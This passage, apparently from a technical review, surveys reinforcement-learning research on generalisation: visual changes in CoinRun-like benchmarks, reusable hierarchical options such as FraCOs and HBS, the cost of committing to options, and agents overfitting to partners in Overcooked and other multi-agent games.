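Here O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws picture o for state s. If an agent at the edge of a pit jumps with probability 0.9 against a black background and 0.3 against a purple one, changing the colour in effect replaces its policy with a worse one. Any drop in its score must come from such changes, because everything else is the same.

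The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. The researchers trained PPO agents for 25 million steps, with ten runs per pair, and counted an episode as a success if the character covered nearly the whole course.

| What changes | Success in training settings | Success in test settings |
|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 |
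| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colours of the layout | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 |

With filters, the agents almost never finished the course in time, although they covered only about 12% less distance.

Individual pairs are more informative than these averages. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% on the same three colours. After training on three photographs, agents lost nothing on a fourth. A little variety in the background was evidently enough to prevent most of the loss, and a Procgen experiment that only adds seeds could not have identified the background as the feature to vary. The harm done by other objects on the screen varied widely. When the agent's character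 was a teal circle, seven objects of the same shape and colour cut success by 92%, and indigo circles cut it by 42%. When the character was a skeleton, other skeletons cut success by only 1.4%.

The group averages depend on which pairs each group contains. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial run, partly to include both mild and severe failures, and the layout colours group has only one pair. They also recorded the best result at any point during training, separately for the training and test settings, so the two figures may describe different versions of the agent. Keshari warns about this kind of ambiguity. The method shows how well an agent could do if someone knew the best moment to stop training, and it probably makes the test results look better than a finished agent's.

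A simple reference policy that always runs right and jumps succeeds in 59% of episodes, about as often as trained agents do when their character's appearance changes. Its return is far worse because each jump is penalised, so the researchers advise considering success and return together.

They also tried data augmentation on the eight hardest pairs. Covering parts of the picture with random colours helped in seven of them, though large gaps remained. Randomly cropping and resizing the picture stopped the agent from learning the game at all. The researchers think this is because the agent needs exact positions on the screen to time its jumps. Random cropping had been the best augmentation in about half of the Procgen games, but that version only shifted the picture by a few pixels and didn't change its scale.

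## Fracture Cluster Options: reusing behaviour from earlier tasks

Most of the methods tested on Procgen try to make a single policy work on every level. An agent could instead keep pieces of behaviour that worked in earlier tasks as options and recombine them in new ones. This requires deciding which pieces are worth keeping. In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2025) identify such pieces automatically by looking for short patterns that recur in the solutions to many tasks. They call the resulting options Fracture Cluster Options, or FraCOs.

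### From old solutions to new options

The method begins with agents that have each learned to solve one task. They play their tasks again, and the algorithm keeps the episodes whose return passes a set threshold. It cuts these episodes into fractures. A fracture is a state together with the next b actions that the agent took from it:

φ = (s, a₁, …, a_b)

With b = 2, for example, standing below a doorway and then stepping up twice is one fracture.

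The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups similar fractures. In the grid worlds of the first experiments, the agent sees a 7 × 7 window of its surroundings. Walking up through a doorway looks much the same in one room as in another, so fractures from the two rooms can end up in the same group.

The algorithm scores each group by how useful it is likely to be in future tasks:

U = ⅓ × [ (n + 1) / (N + 2) + c / C − Σ pₖ log pₖ ]

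Here N is the number of tasks so far and n is the number whose solution contains the group. The first fraction estimates the chance that the group will appear in the solution to another task. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate cautious, so a group found in the only task so far gets 2/3 instead of 1. The second fraction is the group's share of all fractures, with c occurrences out of C. In the last term, pₖ is the group's share of the fractures in task k, and the sum runs over the tasks. This term is an entropy, meant to favour groups that turn up in many tasks.

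Suppose the agents have solved four mazes and each solution contains ten fractures. One group of fractures, moves through a doorway, occurs twice in every maze. Another, moves along the north wall, occurs eight times in one maze and never in the others. The scores below use base-10 logarithms.

| Group | Chance of appearing | Share of all fractures | Entropy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a doorway | 5/6 = 0.83 | 8/40 = 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
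| Along the north wall | 2/6 = 0.33 | 8/40 = 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Both groups are equally common overall, but the doorway moves score much higher because every maze needed them. The entropy term roughly measures this. −p log p peaks when p is about 0.37 and falls to zero at 1, so a group that made up the whole of every solution would score zero on this term. Cannon and Şimşek compared the three terms only qualitatively, so there are no figures for how much each one contributes.

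In a grid of nine rooms, using solutions to 100 tasks, most of the eight highest-scoring groups led the agent through the gaps between rooms. The top group moved the agent away from its starting point in every sensible direction without retracing its steps.

The highest-scoring groups become options. An option is available in a state if at least one sequence of b actions from that state is likely enough to belong to the group. Its policy carries out the most likely of these sequences. The option ends when the sequence is complete, or earlier if nothing in the group fits the current state. The options then stay fixed, and the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning when to use an option and when to take a single action.

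To build a second level, the algorithm repeats the process with agents that can use the new options. Their solutions mix single actions with options, so a fracture can now contain "go through the doorway" as one of its steps. With b = 2, a first-level option lasts at most two time steps and a fourth-level option at most 16.

Longer sequences would give longer options with fewer levels, but the agent has to check which sequences fit each state. With four moves and 20 options to choose from, there are 576 possible sequences of two and 331,776 of four. Cannon and Şimşek therefore kept the sequence length, b, at 2 in the grid worlds and stopped at three or four levels.

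### New goals and new mazes

The agents in the grid worlds used tabular Q-learning. They earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.001 per time step. In the first experiment, each maze stayed the same and only the goal moved. Agents found options while solving tasks with 50 goal positions, and the researchers held out ten others for testing. They added 20 options at each of four levels and compared agents that had one, two, three or four levels. In all three mazes, agents with more levels learned to reach the unseen goals faster.

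The second experiment changed the maze as well. It used MetaGrid, an environment that builds mazes by joining 7 × 7 blocks at random. The options at each level came from 100 mazes of 14 × 14 squares, and the test used new mazes of that size and larger ones of 21 × 21. Deeper hierarchies again learned faster. The blocks are the same size as the agent's window, so much of what the agent saw in a new maze would have looked familiar. The experiment shows that options can help when known parts appear in a new arrangement, but it doesn't test them on new parts.

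In both experiments the agents trained on the held-out tasks, so neither was a zero-shot test. Cannon and Şimşek measured how quickly returns rose during that training. They also reset the higher-level policy before each test, so an agent started with useful behaviours but had to learn which to use first. An option for reaching a doorway, for example, is of limited help at first if the agent hasn't learned which doorway leads to the goal. Faster learning is valuable wherever an agent can practise, but the CoinRun and Procgen test scores measure performance on new levels without practice.

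### Procgen with a borrowed policy

Pictures are much harder to group than grid windows. HDBSCAN failed to find meaningful groups in Procgen, even after a neural network had compressed the images. The researchers therefore grouped fractures in these games by their actions alone, so all fractures with the actions "up, up, right" went into one group, whatever was on the screen. They trained a separate neural network to recognise the states where each option could start.

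A draft of *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Hierarchical Options* (2024) describes another shortcut in the Procgen version. Every option used the same policy, saved from the agent that had produced the fractures. Choosing an option therefore meant handing control to an already trained agent for three decisions. This makes the Procgen version a weaker test of the idea behind FraCOs, because the benefit could come from reusing a competent policy rather than from the patterns the usefulness score selected.

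The experiments used eight Procgen games with easy levels, black backgrounds and a single visual theme. Agents first trained for 20 million time steps on the first 100 levels of a game and formed 25 options at each of two levels of hierarchy. The researchers then reset the higher-level policy and trained the agents for another 5 million steps, periodically testing them on familiar levels and on levels beyond the first 100. They also reset the image-processing layers in one version of FraCOs and kept them in another.

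The three baselines were PPO and PPG, which had no options, and OC-PPO, which combined PPO with the option-critic method. That method adjusts its options during training to increase the reward from the task. OC-PPO learned 25 options in the same 20-million-step warm-up. Over eight runs, both versions of FraCOs had higher average returns than all three baselines on both familiar and new levels. Cannon and Şimşek published these results as charts, without exact scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with the gains of UCB-DrAC or IDAAC. A remark that PPG had a smaller generalisation gap appears in the draft but not in the final version.

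The comparison with OC-PPO is reasonably even, since neither method had its settings tuned for these games. The comparison with PPO and PPG is harder to interpret because the paper describes a warm-up for the option-based methods but none for these two. If PPO and PPG had only the 5 million steps, FraCOs had five times as much experience of each game and could use a policy trained for 20 million steps. Continuing to train that saved policy with PPO alone would show whether the options helped.

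### Choosing an option on arrival

To succeed zero-shot, an agent needs some way to choose between its options before it has practised the new task. Planning could provide one. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, developed an agent called AgentOWL whose options each have a goal, such as touching a particular object. An option runs until it reaches its goal or runs out of time. The agent also learns a model that predicts

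p_o(f′ | s)

which is the probability that a set of goals f′ will hold when option o ends, if it starts in state s. The agent can use this model to try out sequences of options before acting. A language model writes the short programs that make up the model, so it can learn from little data.

The researchers tested AgentOWL in three Atari games that are hard to explore, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in a simulated block-stacking task. It mastered more options than the baselines with less data, where mastery meant reaching the goal in at least half of the last 100 attempts. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also report that it generalised to new situations without further training, which the baselines could not do. However, AgentOWL had considerable help, because it received a list of objects instead of a picture and the researchers arranged its goals by hand from easy to difficult.

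### Longer plans or better exploration

Cannon and Şimşek found that agents with deeper hierarchies learned faster, and depth could help in at least two ways. An agent that chooses among long behaviours makes fewer decisions between its starting point and a distant reward, so it may more easily work out which decisions earned that reward. Alternatively, long behaviours may take the agent to more places.

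A random walk shows how large the exploration effect could be. On an open grid, an agent that takes n steps in random directions typically ends up about √n squares from its start. If it keeps each random direction for L steps, the distance grows to about √(nL). After 64 steps, that is 8 squares if the agent picks a new direction every step and 32 if it picks one every 16 steps. The agent with longer runs finds distant goals sooner, even without having learned when to turn.

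The settings in the grid experiments make the exploration explanation more plausible. Cannon and Şimşek gave options high starting values in the Q-table, which encourages an agent to keep trying them until experience lowers those values. In a three-level hierarchy, the scaling factor was 100 for the deepest options, 10 for the middle level and about 4.6 for the first. Adding a level therefore changed both what the agent could do and what it tried first. Deeper agents also had more options and drew on more rounds of earlier training. Equal starting values at every level would remove one of these differences. Another useful comparison would be an agent without options that gets an exploration bonus, like the one that helped Jiang and colleagues' table-based agent.

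The clearest evidence on this question comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels in which a successful human game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, identifies NetHack as a good domain for studying the benefits of hierarchy because players have to combine immediate tactics with distant goals. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit there, but its experiments suggest that the benefit came from exploration.

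Their method, HBS, starts from five reward functions supplied by the designer. They reward the agent for revealing more of the map, returning to a higher floor, improving its armour, eating and gaining experience. A controller gives each reward a weight ρᵢ and decides how long the weights should apply, from 1 to 128 time steps. A lower-level policy then tries to maximise

r = ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + … + ρ₅R₅

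The controller is judged only on how much of the dungeon the agent reveals. It sets each weight to one of three values, which gives 243 possible combinations. An earlier method, SOL, could follow only one of the rewards at a time.

HBS learned more slowly than SOL and PPO at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion time steps and had a higher return at the end of the 40 billion. It was the only method that regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon. Ordinary PPO tended to keep going down, so if it missed the entrance to a side branch, it never went back.

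To find out whether the controller was planning further ahead, Matthews and colleagues varied its discount factor γ. Rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 2,000 for γ = 0.9995. PPO improved as γ rose to 0.9995 and collapsed above that, so looking ahead matters in NetHack. But the controller's γ made little difference to HBS. Even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, HBS beat PPO with γ = 0.9995. These runs lasted 8 billion steps.

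The lower-level policy kept a γ of 0.999 throughout, so it could still account for rewards about 1,000 steps away. The experiment therefore shows only that HBS doesn't need a far-sighted controller, and the agent as a whole may still need to account for distant rewards.

In another test, the researchers started with two reward functions and added the other three one at a time. HBS generally improved with more reward functions, while SOL got worse. They conclude that the advantage could come from better exploration, with the controller automatically adjusting bonus rewards during an episode. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the discount factor. A mixture of rewards also lets the agent behave in ways that no single reward would produce, which could raise its score without extra exploration. PPO received its bonus rewards in fixed proportions, which the researchers chose from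 a few of the 81 combinations they considered, so a better fixed mixture might exist.

HBS still needs a hierarchy to change the weights during play, so its success is evidence about why hierarchy helps, not a reason to abandon it. It is also a limited test of transfer, because the agents were trained and scored in the same game with the same designer-supplied rewards. For FraCOs, the HBS result means that faster learning with deeper options does not by itself show that the agent makes better long-range decisions.

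### What it costs to commit

An agent that runs an option to its end can't switch to another partway through. This is harmless if everything goes as expected, but if a random event pushes the agent towards a better route, it may carry on with an option that is no longer the best choice. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates two losses that result. The agent may finish options that it should have dropped, and it may have learned a poor higher-level policy because training assumed that it would always finish them.

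They calculated both losses exactly for a small grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1 and one square has a 50% chance of moving the agent further. The options stay the same in all four cases.

| Higher-level policy trained to | Return if it finishes each option | Return if it chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

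Letting the first agent switch options before they finish saves one step on average, and retraining it with switching allowed saves another three. The retrained agent performs worst of all when it must finish each option, because its policy relies on being able to switch.

Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step can't reduce the return in a two-level hierarchy if the higher-level policy was optimal for the way it was trained and the rest of the hierarchy stays fixed. The proof extends to deeper hierarchies if the level that chooses again can directly select everything available to the levels below it. They also give an example where that condition doesn't hold and choosing again lowers the return.

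They then trained agents with four or eight learned options in a four-room grid. In "slip" environments, some moves took the agent to a random neighbouring square. In "teleport" environments, some moves took it to a random square anywhere in the grid. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal for agents with eight options when the probability of a random event was 1/3.

| Environment | Finishes each option | Same policy, chooses again at every step | Trained to choose again |
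|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The averages fell in the same order in all twelve combinations of environment, probability and number of options, although some varied widely between runs. Committing to an option also did more harm under randomness in a simulated task where a four-legged robot has to reach a target. Choosing again at every step raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% in a randomised version, but only from 91.7% to 94.0% in the ordinary one. An opponent's unexpected move could make commitment harmful in the same way.

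The agents in the last column of the table did not choose again at every step while they were gathering data. They finished their options, but the algorithm updated the higher-level value of option ω as if the agent could switch at the next step:

V(s, ω) ← r + γ × max V(s′, ω′), taken over the options ω′

When Liu and Jing made agents reconsider at every step from the start of training, the agents learned less well, apparently because they lost the long, purposeful runs that had helped them explore. This fits Matthews and colleagues' explanation, since commitment helped the agents collect experience but hindered them once they had learned.

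A fourth-level FraCO in a grid world can commit the agent for up to 16 steps, so this problem affects it wherever the maze contains random events. The Procgen version is probably less affected, because its options last at most nine steps and the saved policy still reacts to each new image while an option runs.

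## Overcooked and other cooperative games: agents that only work with their training partners

The experiments so far tested agents that act alone. With a second player, an agent can also overfit to its partner, like the maze agents that always passed on the left. Researchers have measured this overfitting in small grid games and in the cooking game Overcooked, where they also paired agents with people.

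### How a private convention forms

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, use a game called Dual Destination to show how two agents come to depend on each other. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of an open grid. Two green squares, one above the agents and one below, are equally far from both. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each step that the agents spend on different green squares gives a reward of 3. Red can go up and blue down, or the other way round, for the same reward.

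Suppose each agent makes a single choice. If red goes up with probability p and blue goes up with probability q, they end on different squares with probability

S(p, q) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Raising p changes S at a rate of 1 − 2q. If blue starts at q = 0.45, this rate is 0.1, so training makes red go up more often. Once p is above 0.5, raising q changes S at a negative rate, 1 − 2p, so training makes blue go down more often. The pair ends at p = 1 and q = 0. A small initial imbalance in the other direction leads to p = 0 and q = 1, so the outcome depends on the random seed.

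The result is a private convention, an arbitrary choice that works only with partners who made the same one. In a cooperative game, neither partner gains by changing its half of the convention alone, whereas in a competitive game an opponent can exploit a fixed habit and force the player to change it.

### Exchanging partners

Training scores don't show whether agents rely on a private convention, because their training partners share it. In a cross-play test, the experimenter trains several teams separately, usually with the same algorithm but different random seeds, and then swaps members between them. The following scores for three teams are invented.

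| | Blue from team A | Blue from team B | Blue from team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from team A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Red from team B | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Red from team C | 8 | 2 | 11 |

The diagonal contains the scores of partners that trained together, and their mean, D̄, is 10. The other six scores come from pairs of strangers, and their mean, Ō, is 21/6, or 3.5. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint-policy correlation matrix and calculate the proportional loss

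R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Here the loss is 0.65, so agents lose 65% of their return when they play with a stranger. The individual cells show that teams A and C use the same convention and team B uses the opposite one.

The test can miss a convention that every team happens to share. If each team settles on one of two conventions at random, all three choose the same one a quarter of the time. The loss is then close to zero, although the agents would fail with a partner that used the other convention. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different algorithms.

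Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind measured the loss in grid games where each agent sees only the area around it. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both score once both have reached their destinations. Some agents learned alongside one another. Others trained with deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), which builds policies in levels. The lowest level acts at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. The table shows the two players' combined returns.

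| Game | Independent: same team | Strangers | Loss | DCH: same team | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

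The published losses for the medium map differ from those calculated from its returns, 60.7% and 13.1%, but DCH greatly reduces the loss either way. Laser tag is competitive, so agents can overfit to a co-player outside cooperative games too. The loss grew with map size, as agents saw less of what was happening. There was almost no loss in gathering and pathfind, presumably because an agent can do well in those games without adjusting to the other player.

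On the large map, three levels of DCH reduced the loss to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels. Lanctot and colleagues suggest viewing the method as regularisation by opponents and teammates. Like other regularisers, it can lower the training score. In pathfind, where there was hardly any loss to reduce, the combined return of agents that had trained together fell from 108.73 to 90.15.

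### Favourite landmarks

Training with several versions of each partner does not always help. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. The agents lost reward for every landmark that had no agent near it and for every collision. The algorithm was MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critics receive every agent's observations and actions during training.

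After 100,000 training episodes, the agents in one run covered all three landmarks in 48% of test episodes, and each agent had a favourite landmark. The researchers then placed each agent with two scripted partners, nicknamed "Sheldon" agents, which each always went to their own landmark and left the third free. The table shows how often an agent took each landmark in its original team's successful episodes, and how often the new team succeeded when only that landmark was free.

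| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: usual choice | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: success with scripted partners | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: usual choice | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: success with scripted partners | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3: usual choice | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3: success with scripted partners | 5% | 2% | 78% |

When the scripted partners left an agent's favourite landmark free, the team succeeded more often than the original team had, so the partners were not hard to work with. But when they left its least favourite free, success fell to 2% or 3%. The other runs showed a similar pattern.

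The researchers tried three remedies and reported the success rates only in a chart. In one, each of the three positions in the team had an ensemble of policies, so every agent trained with more varied partners. The agents then did better with their training partners but still failed with the scripted ones, possibly because all the policies for a given position could still prefer the same landmark, so the partners varied in detail but not in where they went. In another, all three agents shared one network, which made them much worse together but better with scripted partners.

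The most successful remedy was to shuffle the order of the agents at the start of each episode. The order determines where each co-player's data appear in an agent's observation, so the agent could no longer rely on the first-listed co-player behaving in a particular way. Agents trained with shuffling succeeded about equally often with trained and scripted partners. They still trained with only two other agents, so shuffling did not expose them to new kinds of partner.

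To answer the question in the paper's title, Matiisen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from one agent's internal activity which landmark another agent would finally cover. The classifier was right 50–70% of the time when it used the network's first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It did less well from the raw observations, so the network had made the information more explicit. The researchers used shuffled agents because, with ordinary ones, the classifier could score well by always naming a partner's favourite landmark. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ordinary agents encoded where their partners were going but failed to use that information.

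Agents may learn about their partners only if the game rewards them for it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies this in Overcooked because an agent's best policy there depends on traits of its partner that it can't observe directly.

### Overcooked with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players a reward of 20. Melting Pot, a later suite of multi-agent games, also includes cooking games.

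Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues expected it to work less well in cooperation, where an agent that expects perfect play can do very badly with a fallible partner. They illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, expecting perfect play is safe because the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner also plays well, but if the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

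The experiment used five kitchen layouts. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks have to move round a loop without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone. For each layout, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and split them into two halves. They trained one network to imitate the players in the first half and used it as a training partner. They trained a second network in the same way on the other half and used it in place of a person in the tests.

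Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of three agents, scored very well with their own partners, but when paired with the simulated person, they struggled even to match a network that only imitated people. PPO agents trained with the human model did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model did better than both other types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Overall, their advantage was significant over self-play (p = 0.01) and over population training (p < 0.01). These figures leave out 41 games, including some in which participants mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

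The differences were smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people can adapt to an agent's habits and the simulated person could not. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually relied on both players moving in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. If a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another layout, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

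Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model's erratic play simply exposed the agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely because a planning algorithm that made a new joint plan after every move could handle any situation, yet it still scored far worse with the simulated person than with a copy of itself. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts.

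Later work supports the explanation they doubted. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on situations that an unknown partner might create. They concluded that most failures with new partners in Overcooked occur because agents had not met such situations in training, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. In their new version, which gives players different information and adds chance events, even exhaustive training on such situations was not enough for agents to coordinate with new partners. A good score with a new partner in the original game may show only that an agent can cope with unfamiliar situations.

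### New kitchens in place of new partners

Jha and colleagues carried out a version of the experiment that Carroll's group had proposed. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by self-play on a great many layouts. If S(π, π′; m) is the return when policies π and π′ play together in layout m, CEC maximises

J_layouts(π) = E[ S(π, π; m) ], averaged over layouts m

Population methods usually keep one layout, m₀, and vary the partner:

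J_partners(π) = E[ S(π, π′; m₀) ], averaged over partners π′

In Dual Destination, CEC agents trained with starting positions and green squares that changed every episode. Agents from separate runs then scored 0.931 together on the original arrangement, which they had not seen in training and where perfect play would score 0.955. Agents trained with a population of partners adapted to unfamiliar partners on that arrangement but failed when the squares moved. One plausible reason for CEC's success is that a rule such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares can be anywhere, while "take the nearer square" works in many arrangements, so separate teams might all discover it.

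For Overcooked, a program took the walls of one of the five standard layouts, placed the pots, ingredients and other objects at random, and sometimes rotated the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The five standard layouts were kept for testing. Two of the rival methods were fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, and E3T, which adds random actions to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. Both trained on each test layout separately, and every method trained for 3 billion steps.

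CEC nevertheless had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts. On 100 new kitchens from the generator, FCP and E3T scored zero. Eighty people also played with the agents in the two hardest standard layouts. With these partners, CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T. People rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often.

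*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less hopeful result. Its benchmark also tests agents on the five standard layouts, but it trains them in kitchens whose walls and objects are placed from scratch. The paper compares random generation with methods that choose or build levels to suit the agent's progress. The best method was PAIRED, in which a second network learns to design the levels. Even so, its agents averaged only 13.12 on the test layouts when playing with copies of themselves, while agents trained directly on those layouts averaged 216.76.

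The next table shows average returns with unfamiliar partners, drawn from FCP populations of 24 agents trained on the layout in question.

| Layout | Random agent | PAIRED agent | Agent trained on the test layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.4 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
| Cramped Room | 66.0 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 20.5 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
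| Forced Coordination | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 |

PAIRED agents scored 72.2 in Cramped Room, only slightly more than the 66.0 scored by an agent acting at random. The random agent scores this high because a capable partner can make soup there alone. PAIRED agents clearly did better than random ones only in Asymmetric Advantages.

### Where the two studies disagree

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that Jha's training kitchens are variations on the test kitchens. They are right about the layouts, because Jha's generator reuses the walls of the five test layouts and rejects a kitchen only if its objects are in the same places as in a held-out one. The 100 additional test kitchens come from the same generator, so they are a mild test, like new seeds in CoinRun. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them on 32 kitchens made by rotating, mirroring and squeezing simple layouts. The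 agents averaged 0.46, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED.

Jha and colleagues point out that the Challenge's generator can produce impossible kitchens, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the randomly generated ones could not be solved. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained their agents for about 400 million steps, less than a seventh as many as CEC. The low scores may reflect unsolvable training kitchens and short training as well as the difficulty of the task.

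The objection is weaker against Jha's claim about partners. FCP and E3T had the advantage of training on the exact test layouts, but CEC still had the better cross-play score. The retrained CEC agents scored 0.46 on a test of new layouts, not new partners. Agents that can't make soup with a copy of themselves provide no evidence about conventions. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also found some benefit from varied kitchens. Its agent trained on layouts selected from 6,000 generated ones. In five unseen layouts, it did better with a simulated person than agents trained on layouts selected by other methods did.

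### Varying both

In J_layouts, the partner is always the agent itself, so training on varied layouts never penalises a convention that works in all of them, such as always going round clockwise. Adding more kitchens won't remove that convention, just as adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end won't stop an agent from running right.

Jha and colleagues tried to vary both environments and partners by adding E3T's random partner actions to CEC, but the average cross-play score on the standard layouts fell from 130.51 to 28.21. The noise slowed learning, and they suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

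Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a combination that works. Two of the four researchers had also worked on CEC. Their method, CECP, first trains several CEC agents separately and saves each at an early, middle and late stage. It then trains a new agent with these fixed partners on varied layouts:

J_both(π) = E[ S(π, π′; m) ], averaged over layouts m and partners π′

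The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game from its memory of the episode and its own action. To do this well, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

The researchers tested the method in a grid game where both players must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner, but with a new partner they scored only about half as much as CECP. Varied layouts had therefore not prevented the agents from forming conventions that new partners didn't share. The same was true in Overcooked, where some CEC agents set off clockwise from one corner of Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise, the same disagreement that had caused collisions with people in 2019.

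CECP had the best average cross-play score on the standard layouts and on 100 new kitchens, and it scored significantly higher than CEC and four population or partner-adaptation methods in a test with 73 people. Its training partners were no more varied than FCP's (0.30 against 0.31 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation), so greater diversity doesn't explain the result.

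Zhang and colleagues could also estimate a partner's skill from CECP's internal activity, with increasing accuracy as an episode went on, but they could not do this with CEC. In one situation in Coordination Ring, CECP put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it went to the other pot to make sure at least one soup got finished. This goes further than Matiisen's classifier, since the agent's behaviour changes with what it has apparently inferred. But the network seems to track general skill more than a partner's particular intentions.

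Training on varied layouts can thus replace some of the variety in partners, particularly where agents fail because they have met too few situations, but it does not remove conventions that work in every layout. It is less certain how well CECP copes with truly unfamiliar kitchens, because it uses Jha's generator, whose layouts overlap with the test layouts. The test with people covered only two layouts and left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, also combine varied partners with generated layouts. They create the partners during training by mixing the agent's own policy with biased random behaviour, which avoids training a population first.

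## Running with Scissors: options as responses to opponents

An agent that misjudges the other player wastes time in Overcooked but loses in a competitive game, where the opponent may also benefit from hiding its plans. In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a game around this problem and an agent, OPRE, to play it. Each of OPRE's options is a way of responding to a kind of opponent. After training only against other OPRE agents, it beat unfamiliar opponents clearly more often than chance, which conventional agents did not.

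The design also addresses an old difficulty with options. It is easy to build a strong policy from good options, or to split a strong policy into options, but hard to get either without the other. Fracture Cluster Options avoid this problem by splitting solutions to earlier tasks into options. OPRE instead uses the fact that different opponents require different responses.

### The game and its payoffs

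Running with Scissors is two-player rock-paper-scissors on a grid of 13 × 21 squares. The first version of *Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules. The players start at random positions and see only a 4 × 4 area around themselves. Thirty-six squares hold a rock, a paper or a pair of scissors. Half of these always hold the same resource, and the rest get a random one. Each player begins with one of each resource and picks up more by stepping on them. Either player can end the episode by tagging the other at close range, and it doesn't matter who tags whom. If neither does, the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

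The players' holdings then determine the reward:

r = 100 × (v / ‖v‖) M (v′ / ‖v′‖)ᵀ

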